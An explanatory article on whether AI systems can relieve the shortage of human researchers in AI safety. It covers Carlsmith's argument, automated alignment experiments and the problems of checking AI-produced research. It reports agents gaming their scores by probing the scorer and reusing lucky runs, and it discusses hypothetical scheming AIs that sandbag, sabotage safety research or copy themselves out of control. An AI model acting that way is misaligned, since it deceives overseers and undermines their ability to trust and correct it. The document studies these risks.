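# AI labor and the shortage of researcher time in AI safety

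## Why might a shortage of researcher time hold back AI safety?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and to check that they do. Since 2022, some researchers have argued that people may be too few and too slow for this work, and that AI systems should do a growing share of it. "AI labor" means research that AI systems do in place of people or alongside them.

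The argument uses the economic idea of a binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output now, so that only more of that input would raise output. A bakery with one oven and plenty of flour would make more bread with a second oven, but not with more flour. Safety research needs skilled people, computing power, access to advanced models, good ideas about what to try, and ways of telling whether a result is right. Calling researcher time the binding constraint today therefore implies that the field has enough of everything else. The best-known version of the argument is a more modest, conditional claim about the near future. It holds that safety falls behind if human researchers still set its pace when they no longer set the pace of capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able.

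### How many people do the work

The field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, respectively. McAleese listed 70 technical organizations and guessed each one's headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work. By these estimates, the UK's AI Security Institute was the largest with 50 people, while Anthropic had 40 and OpenAI 15.

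The company figures are probably too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, compared with 30 in the table, and McAleese acknowledged that employees who work on safety only some of the time could raise the count considerably. Another commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 version and inferred that the true current number is 50 to 100 percent higher, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. That inference is shaky because McAleese had also changed how the model fills in past years.

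The number of technical AI safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year on McAleese's fitted curve, a rate that doubles the field in a little under four years. A commenter who compared this with other data thought the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year.

None of this shows that people are the scarce input. The discussion under the post compared the Apollo program, which had some 400,000 workers, with the law of universal gravitation, which one person worked out.

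### From a 2022 proposal to a company plan

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automating the research would let organizations turn computing power, and so money, into progress. He also doubted that people could solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, so he proposed the more modest goal of building an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike acknowledged the plan's main drawback. Day-to-day alignment experiments look much like other machine learning work, so an AI that could do them might speed up capabilities research even more than alignment research.

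A year later, OpenAI adopted the idea as a company plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems in stages. To make sure it could trust the automated researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to judge, to search automatically for bad behavior, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

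The team no longer exists, but in May 2026 *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, still described its approach, automation, as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. The paper went on to criticize the proposal.

### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument most fully in two essays in March and April 2025. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic that November to help design the character and constitution of its Claude models. The essays predate the move, which matters a little because an AI company has an obvious interest in a safety plan that involves building more capable AI.

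The argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems will do more and more of the work of capabilities research, and each new generation will do it better than the last. Progress could become very fast.
2. Making a superintelligence safe may take a great deal of difficult research.
3. People are "slow, and scarce", as Carlsmith put it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*.
4. If safety research has to wait for people while capabilities research does not, AI systems will probably soon be too capable for anyone to control.
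5. So safety research must draw on AI labor to a comparable degree, or someone must hold AI development back.

Carlsmith says a shortage of researcher time might not hold back AI safety if alignment needs only a little work, or if advanced AI is far enough off that people have time to do a lot. He thinks it unwise to count on either. He also doesn't expect governments and companies to manage a long worldwide pause, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on any plan that relies only on a pause or only on human researchers. He still considers capability restraint (slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it) extremely important, even if AI systems turn out to be good at alignment research.

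Suppose, using invented figures, that safety needs 5,000 researcher-years of work before anyone can safely build a certain very capable system. A field of 500 people would finish that work in ten years. If capabilities researchers also need ten years to build the system, the safety work will be ready in time. But if AI cuts those ten years of capabilities research to one, while people still do all the safety work, they will have completed only 500 researcher-years when the system arrives, with 4,500 still to do.

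If safety needs *N* researcher-years and has *P* people working for *T* years, the shortfall is *N* − *P* × *T*. Faster capabilities research reduces *T* without changing *N*. Hiring raises *P*, but at the 21 percent growth rate in McAleese's data, a field of 500 would have only 605 people a year later. If safety needed 5,000 researcher-years and 500 people had one year, AI labor would have to produce nine times as much as the human staff to fill the gap. If restraint extended that year to three, the staff would supply 1,500 researcher-years and AI labor would have to supply the other 3,500, a little over twice as much as the staff. This is a good reason to want both restraint and AI labor.

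The result depends heavily on *N*, which nobody has measured. If *N* is 400, there is no shortfall. The calculation also treats researcher-years as interchangeable, but when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, ten times the labor does not make the work go ten times as fast.

### Two feedback loops and three "security factors"

Carlsmith describes the race between AI capabilities research and AI safety research as a pair of feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use their best AI systems to build better ones, then use those to build better ones still. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are safe at their present level of capability to get better at handling AI. This lets them safely use a more capable system, whose labor helps them improve further.

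Two lines describe where a developer stands. The capability frontier is the most capable AI that the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range is the most capable AI that it could build and deploy safely. Trouble starts when the frontier passes the edge of the range. What keeps that from happening, in Carlsmith's scheme, is a set of three "security factors":

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and it moves the edge of the safety range outward. Alignment research belongs here, and so does work on the outside world, such as using AI to check large amounts of software for security holes so that a rogue system has fewer places to go.
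- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. AI systems could design and run tests of other AI systems, or make forecasts, which have the advantage that events later prove them right or wrong.
- **Capability restraint** keeps the frontier from moving when it should not. AI systems might help here by finding deals that rival developers could accept, or by improving the technology for checking that everyone keeps to them.

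So AI labor can help safety in more ways than by adding alignment researchers, although Carlsmith considers automated alignment research its most important use. The aim is for the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he added that this has to hold at every stage. But restraint also stalls the safety loop, because a developer that stops at today's level doesn't get the better AI labor that the next level would have brought to safety work. Carlsmith would therefore most like to use any limited capacity for restraint in what he calls the "sweet spot", where AI can already help safety greatly but cannot yet disempower humanity.

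### Why build a researcher first?

The plan seems circular at first because it relies on help from a very capable AI before people know how to align one. Some researchers reject it for this reason and think that people must first make radical progress on alignment themselves.

Carlsmith answers by comparing two routes. On the humans-only path, people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence with no AI labor in the core research. On the alignment MVP path, they first build an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then carry on with its help. (This is a more exact bar than Leike's, which asked only for an AI that speeds the research up.)

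An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP is at most as hard as building an aligned superintelligence. It may well be easier, because weaker systems would also qualify. People might therefore manage to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly, and the MVP could then help them with the remaining alignment work.

That much is close to pure logic, provided that weaker systems are no harder to align than stronger ones, but it doesn't show that building an MVP first saves time. For that, Carlsmith relies on his judgment that an MVP is *much* easier to build, because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring problems of their own. He admits that one could instead think nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is already present in safely automating expert research. He gives folding laundry as an example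 of a task where building a robot first saves no time. Building a helper first is worthwhile when the task is very hard to do alone, the helper would make a big difference, and building the helper is much easier than finishing the task. He thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions.

He also notes that people assume capabilities research will take the same indirect route. They usually picture human engineers automating that research bit by bit and letting the automated researchers continue from there, and hardly anyone imagines the engineers building a superintelligence by hand.

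People could still work in the field after an alignment MVP is built. Carlsmith distinguishes an MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. People could keep supervising an MVP, and might not slow it much if they read the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. Building an MVP first also doesn't end the shortage of researchers, because the same thousand or so people have to build and verify it, with whatever help today's AI systems can give them.

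### A map of the debate or of the problem?

In a comment on Carlsmith's March essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that Carlsmith had asked what the main objections to his plan were, instead of how the plan might go wrong. Carlsmith had sorted those objections into three groups: people may be unable to judge the AI's work, the AI may sabotage it, and an AI capable enough to help may also be able to take over. Wentworth agreed that the objections tend to cluster this way when people argue, but he said the clusters come mostly from social dynamics among the people arguing and need not match the ways real future systems will fail.

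Wentworth also had doubts about the two lines. He noted that every developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. He saw no good reason to treat the lines as separate quantities when most of what people do moves both.

Carlsmith conceded that the essay risked leaning too much on the existing discussion, and that ways of failing are generally a better subject than objections. He then asked which real consideration he had missed, or what mistake he had made. He said that he had tried more complicated schemes for the lines and preferred the simple one, and that an earlier essay in the series had already mentioned the problem of multiple developers.

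The argument from scarce labor holds up fairly well in this exchange. It requires only two rates of progress and a reason to think that one will outpace the other, and it would still stand without the three groups of objections. Wentworth's point about many developers weakens it more, because a careful company could make up its own shortfall of 4,500 researcher-years while a competitor made no such effort.

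### When the ideas are weak

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. His view is more guarded than Carlsmith's and concerns the problem more than the debate about it. He has said that Redwood is less hopeful about automated safety research than the AI companies but more hopeful than most people on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place.

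Greenblatt's goal is AI systems that are capable and wise enough to replace almost all human researchers, and aligned well enough that people would be happy to defer to them on questions nobody can easily check, such as what to do next about AI. This is more demanding than an alignment MVP, which can still work under supervision. He thinks it will be hard to achieve, mostly because the research is very difficult and the best current ideas for it are not very good. He considers getting AI systems to help a smaller problem, and thinks they could help a good deal even if they were scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims that their developers do not share.

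His list of candidate ideas supports this. It includes building many models that scheme on purpose and testing countermeasures on them, and developing AI systems that can reason well only in readable text, so that people who monitor the text could rule out scheming. Later entries include emulating human brains and several long shots. He calls the whole list only semi-plausible, but says a lot of it looks much more attractive with a very large supply of AI labor.

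If Greenblatt is right, nobody knows how many researcher-years the problem requires. The total might be 5,000 or 50,000, or the present ideas might fail however many hours go into them. AI systems that supplied the 4,500 missing researcher-years might therefore not solve the problem, as they would if it were purely a labor shortage. More labor would still be worth having, since AI researchers could try many doubtful ideas at once. But better ideas would raise output too, so researcher time is not a binding constraint in the strict sense.

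In 2022, Leike suggested a possible answer to the worry about ideas. He asked what the best of a hundred, or of a million, alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. Generating that many ideas would turn a shortage of ideas back into a shortage of labor, as long as somebody can tell which ones are good.

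## How much safety research can AI do so far, and what then runs short?

AI agents are already good at safety research whose results are measured by a score, and less dependable at the rest. How much of the field's work they can take over therefore depends on how people judge each piece. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay sorts research on this basis.

He calls a task "number-go-up" if success means improving a clear numerical score. Capabilities research has many such tasks, such as lowering a language model's error when it predicts text. Safety research has some too. For example, a researcher can try to make a model flatter its users less often and count how often it still does.

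In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result and what to try next. These questions are fuzzy, but more experiments or some mathematics can usually settle them, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement this way. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category. One of his examples is an experiment in which language models trained on insecure code became noticeably misaligned.

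That leaves conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because no test is available when they need the answer. Examples include working out how a future AI might cause a disaster, or arguing that a planned system is safe enough to build. Carlsmith doesn't count even work as deep as Einstein's on relativity, since physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP needs no major advance in conceptual research, though he thinks a safe superintelligence probably does need one.

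A newer division, in Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), adds direct alignment work to empirical and conceptual research. Direct work is the engineering job of making a particular AI system more aligned, such as by checking a model's training data for harmful lessons. Cotton-Barratt also counts the design of benchmarks (standard tests that give a score) as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually design them too. AI could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research without automating benchmark design, which he thinks is often the hardest part.

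### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In early 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a task with a measurable score to improve (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, who had proposed the alignment MVP four years earlier, was a co-author.

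The weak teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies was better. Its score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

recovered gap = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap. (These percentages are invented.)

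Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents could invent new methods as well as tune known ones, and they began with the researchers' code. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data partly became practice data.

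The agents also gamed the score. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest, and some changed one answer at a time to learn from the score which answer was correct. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new tricks. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

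The best method also worked on new data, recovering 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method worked on math but made coding worse. When the researchers tried another of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, acknowledges that the team picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

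### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models:

- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief)
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- privacy violations
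- power seeking
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success)
- jailbreaks (giving in to a disguised harmful request)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data)

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an earlier Anthropic agent that reduced a few such failures by retraining models.

The agents in the August study worked in a loop.

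1. Four agents survey the literature and write up known methods as recipes.
2. Five more agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, work on the same failure in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behavior of a stronger model.
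4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result. The agent then tries again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stop rising.

The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result that training closes. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. The program combines the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent that fails to improve the model on one of them gets zero overall, however well it does on the others.

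Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI stages conversations designed to provoke bad behavior in another.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

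The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, while the agents learned from every attempt and made roughly 150 for each failure. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact, but the researchers might have fixed some of those three with a second try. A version of the paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the human methods as "one-shot". Anthropic's figures for deception, 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for people, also need careful reading, because the 20 percent is the average of six researchers' proposals. The best of those proposals came much closer to the agents' best.

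The price difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained models on, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

Starting from a human idea did not help either. In 30 runs, the agents first had to try one researcher's idea faithfully and could then change or abandon it. They did about as well as agents in 30 other runs that chose their own direction. This shows that, for these problems, the agents didn't need a person to choose among the ideas. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had read the same survey of human research. In the April experiment, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague starting point had helped a lot, because agents without one converged on the same few methods.

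In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, this data closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the score that the researchers used for the comparison.

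A model can improve on a benchmark while getting worse at other tasks. The small models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general abilities didn't flag these drops because it could reliably detect only those larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through heavy training on other tasks. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

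The agents also cheated less visibly than in April. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported result. Usually, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

### Work outside Anthropic

A smaller experiment with an OpenAI model supports the same conclusion. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT 6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 model that no longer reliably refused harmful requests. The agent had 12 hours and one graphics processor to restore the refusals. On questions held back until the end, an AI grader found harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments, down from 470 before the repair, compared with 26 for Google's official release. But the repaired model also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, up from none. This increase exceeded the limit of five percentage points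 that Skye and Eam had set, although the model had stayed within that limit on the practice questions.

Agents seem weaker at creating benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people directing research agents to build them and found that the people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The agents were also poor at finding hacks, the places where a solution cheats the measure. These findings fit with how Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research.

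### Greenblatt's attempt to automate whole projects

Ryan Greenblatt built a system to run teams of agents on small empirical safety projects, which are closer to a researcher's ordinary job. He reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE is software engineering) that the agents could complete chunks of work that might take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks, if the work was fairly straightforward.

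The same system did far more on two large software projects, where Greenblatt estimated that it completed three to 12 months of useful work. He thinks this is mainly because software is easy to check. An agent can write a set of tests for a program and keep fixing the program until it passes, so a bad decision does little harm. In research, the agents made poor choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't, and nothing corrected these mistakes. Greenblatt called this lack of judgment his biggest obstacle. He often compensated by having the agents do a project much more thoroughly than a person would, which meant a lot of low-value work.

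These are one person's estimates, and he was using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are older than the model in the August study. He expected AI to manage many weeks of well-specified safety research soon. He also thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

If agents do best where there is a score, the field could create more scores. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks, which might include finding a model's hidden objective or making a small model resist jailbreaks. Nobody has built it yet, though narrower benchmarks exist, such as AuditBench, which tests techniques for auditing a model's alignment. With the larger benchmark, researchers could see which jobs to give to which models, and AI companies would have a leaderboard to compete on. According to the post, people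 would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and some questions are hard to score at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### The part of a project that stays slow

Suppose a safety project takes 100 working days, and AI speeds up 80 of them by a factor of 20. Those 80 days shrink to four, but the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 24 days, so it goes about 4.2 times faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work *s*-fold, then

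speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 20, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2. It cannot exceed 5, even with infinitely fast AI, because the 20 slow days remain. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these shares for safety research as a whole.

Halving the slow part of this project would save ten days, while making the AI another ten times faster would save less than four. In the earlier example, 500 people had one year to do 5,000 researcher-years of work. A 4.2-fold speed-up would let them do about 2,100 researcher-years of it.

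Choosing what to work on is part of the slow fifth. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played" in the April experiment. By August, agents could choose their own directions within a problem, but people still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. Before accepting each benchmark, they also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

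Anthropic suggested after the April experiment that a large volume of ideas might make up for poor research judgment. That is plausible when attempts are quick. At 30 minutes each, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one chip. If each attempt took a week, the same search would take nearly three years on one machine, and the agent's choice of which ideas to try first would matter a great deal. The time each attempt takes probably explains much of the difference between the August results and Greenblatt's experience.

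Checking takes time too. Wen and colleagues say they could still understand and verify the agents' ideas much faster than they could have come up with them, although they expect this to get harder. The August agents produced more methods than people could rerun, which is one reason each method had to come with a written explanation. Where no benchmark can settle whether a result is right, checking depends on human judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can then miss errors.

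More AI labor also doesn't supply more chips. Agents that run 20 times as many experiments need up to 20 times as much computing power, unless they choose their experiments better. Greenblatt found that his agents wasted computing power. Carlsmith thinks alignment has some advantage, because its experiments often need much less computing power than those in capabilities research. That would change if ordinary pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, produced scheming models. Researchers might then have to repeat that stage many times to find a version that didn't.

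Finally, more agents can't shorten a series of experiments when each depends on the one before. Chen and colleagues think this could get worse for alignment as models improve, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Capabilities researchers can often get feedback sooner, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capabilities.

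## Can AI-produced safety research be trusted and checked?

An AI can undermine safety research without any hostile aim. It may be sycophantic and give reviewers the conclusions they already favor, or it may reward hack and get a good grade for bad work. Reviewers may also have no idea how to judge a result, a problem Carlsmith calls cluelessness. Developers train an AI on their judgments of its work, so when those judgments are wrong, the AI learns to produce work that only looks good.

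### Checking the work and checking where it came from

A reader can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through the physics or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most real checking combines them. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because an ordinary suspect could hardly invent so much consistent detail. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could invent such detail more easily.

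An AI's paper is harder to review than a colleague's, even when the two are equally good. Reviewers usually have good grounds to think a colleague is trying to do honest work, so they only need to look for honest mistakes, but they may not have those grounds with an AI.

Researchers hope to get better at checking AI output through "scalable oversight", which uses AI to help people judge AI's work. For example, they can split a hard question into easier ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Nobody knows how much these methods will help. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new string theory this way, however finely the task was divided. But an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and he expects its work to be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

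Researchers can check the process by studying how an AI's behavior carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. They might train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to guess how it will do on difficulty 3, which they can't grade. They can also examine the model's internal workings or read its written reasoning, but careless training can ruin that evidence. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it.

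### How honest agents could reach a wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. The researchers assume that no agent is sabotaging the work, and ask how the developer could still conclude that a dangerous model is safe. That would be worse than finding no way to align the model, because the developer would not know that alignment had failed.

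AI safety is hard to measure because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see what happens. Researchers instead rely on substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much they can infer about the real system from each result. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They compare such flawed judgment to nineteenth-century physicists' belief in an ether that carried light. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

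Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training favors work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested. They may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, or produce so many papers that reviewers have to rush. If agents also begin to design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

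Even when each paper is sound by itself, the errors may not cancel out. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers start out thinking a new model has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and it passes all ten of their studies. A safe model would always pass, while a scheming model would pass any one study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

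Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, even a scheming model passes everything. The probability that a scheming model passes *n* studies is then

*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^*n*

and the chance that the model is scheming is *q*/(1 + *q*). For ten studies, this comes to about 9 percent, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. Another ten studies of the same kind would barely change it. Extra AI labor would therefore help very little here unless some of it went into testing the shared theory.

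Copies of one AI share weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases. Some of these connections go unnoticed until a new model gains an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. Confirming that it had would require a way to grade the harder task. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break an assessment into smaller judgments, but experts would still disagree on some of these, and current methods can't recombine judgments well when their errors are linked.

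The paper therefore proposes experiments to make progress on both. Researchers could give agents the logs of a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, and see whether the agents continue it as well as people did. Non-experts could use AI help to review work that experts can grade. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. In another test, one team would have an AI hide errors in a set of papers, and a second team would try to find them with its own AI help. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar blind test of safety researchers, though its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

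Until someone runs tests like these, the claim that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones rests mainly on argument. Bowkis and colleagues explain how a false assessment could arise but don't estimate how likely it is.

### From experiments to arguments

A year earlier, Carlsmith had offered a partial answer. People have a good record of judging research that experiments can test, so he would automate that research first and then use it to improve the checking of conceptual work.

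Automated researchers could test checking methods on questions with known answers. They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a debate between AIs helps people spot them. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a small civilization and testing forecasts of its future. Automated researchers could study how models behave across a huge range of situations, far more intensively than psychologists can study people.

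He doesn't think this is circular. Engineers might build an AI that can do conceptual alignment research without doing much of it themselves, just as they might build one that can do physics without doing much physics. He also expects some help from companies that want AI to do biology or plan business strategy, because they will have similar trouble checking its work. But their solutions could arrive too late. The stakes also differ, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a failed safety assessment.

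The route works only if a method that can check answers in string theory can also check answers to questions about future AI. Carlsmith admits that such tests are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where people disagree about the answers, although philosophers often agree on what counts as a good argument.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that empirical research is as easy to check as he supposed. The reader had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader thought one group of scientists had not measured what they thought they had. Carlsmith replied that people can probably test such an explanation once an AI suggests it. The reader answered that people can usually verify a flaw that an AI points out, but not an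 AI's assurance that a paper has no flaws. That seems right, and it matters a great deal for safety assessments, which are largely such assurances. Carlsmith's best response was that capabilities research has the same difficulty, because people can't easily tell which good ideas an AI has failed to suggest.

Even if the route works, it could be too slow. Another commenter argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate because people can ultimately judge it by measures such as revenue, but can judge alignment only by opinions that may be wrong. The commenter added that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and said it was part of why capability restraint matters so much.

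*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes how a company could train an AI to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback, and a reckless company might accept the added risk. Alignment may have no such series of steps, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the disaster and adjust the training. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt said that AI research suits AI training because partial progress is visible and separate improvements usually add up.

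The difference is smaller for work on today's models, where Anthropic's agents had alignment scores to improve. Those scores may be a better guide to far more capable systems if AI improves gradually, because evidence from one model is more likely to hold for the next when the steps between them are small.

### When the AI may be scheming

A scheming AI might do excellent capabilities research and subtly bad safety research. If so, success at automating biology would be weak evidence that people could trust the same AI with alignment research.

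Reviewers would also need higher standards to catch an AI that sabotages research. Its errors would be designed to stay hidden long after the work is graded, unlike reward hacking, which aims only for a good grade now. A saboteur might even pass up chances to cheat so that it looks trustworthy. Peer review in physics or biology has rarely had to deal with this kind of sabotage.

Sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does worse work than it can, is a separate problem. A careful reviewer can reject a poor paper but can't tell from the paper whether the AI could have written a better one. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to prevent sandbagging on tasks they can check well, but he treats this as a hypothesis. A scheming AI might also try to copy itself out of the company's control or manipulate the staff, so developers would have to guard against both while the AI was working.

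He sees three ways forward. The best is that the first AIs capable of expert alignment research don't scheme. In April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he noted that an AI doing short, limited tasks may not need the long-term goals that scheming requires. If the AIs do scheme, developers might detect it and train it away, partly with the help of less capable AI.

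The last option is to get useful research from AIs that may be scheming. Developers would have to check the work rigorously, counter sandbagging and block dangerous actions. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would look for another plan first, such as restraint. If developers try it, he wants them to stop as soon as they have enough research to rule out scheming. He is more hopeful about using such AIs for empirical work than for conceptual work, because people can check an experiment without trusting whoever ran it.

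### Does alignment have to come first?

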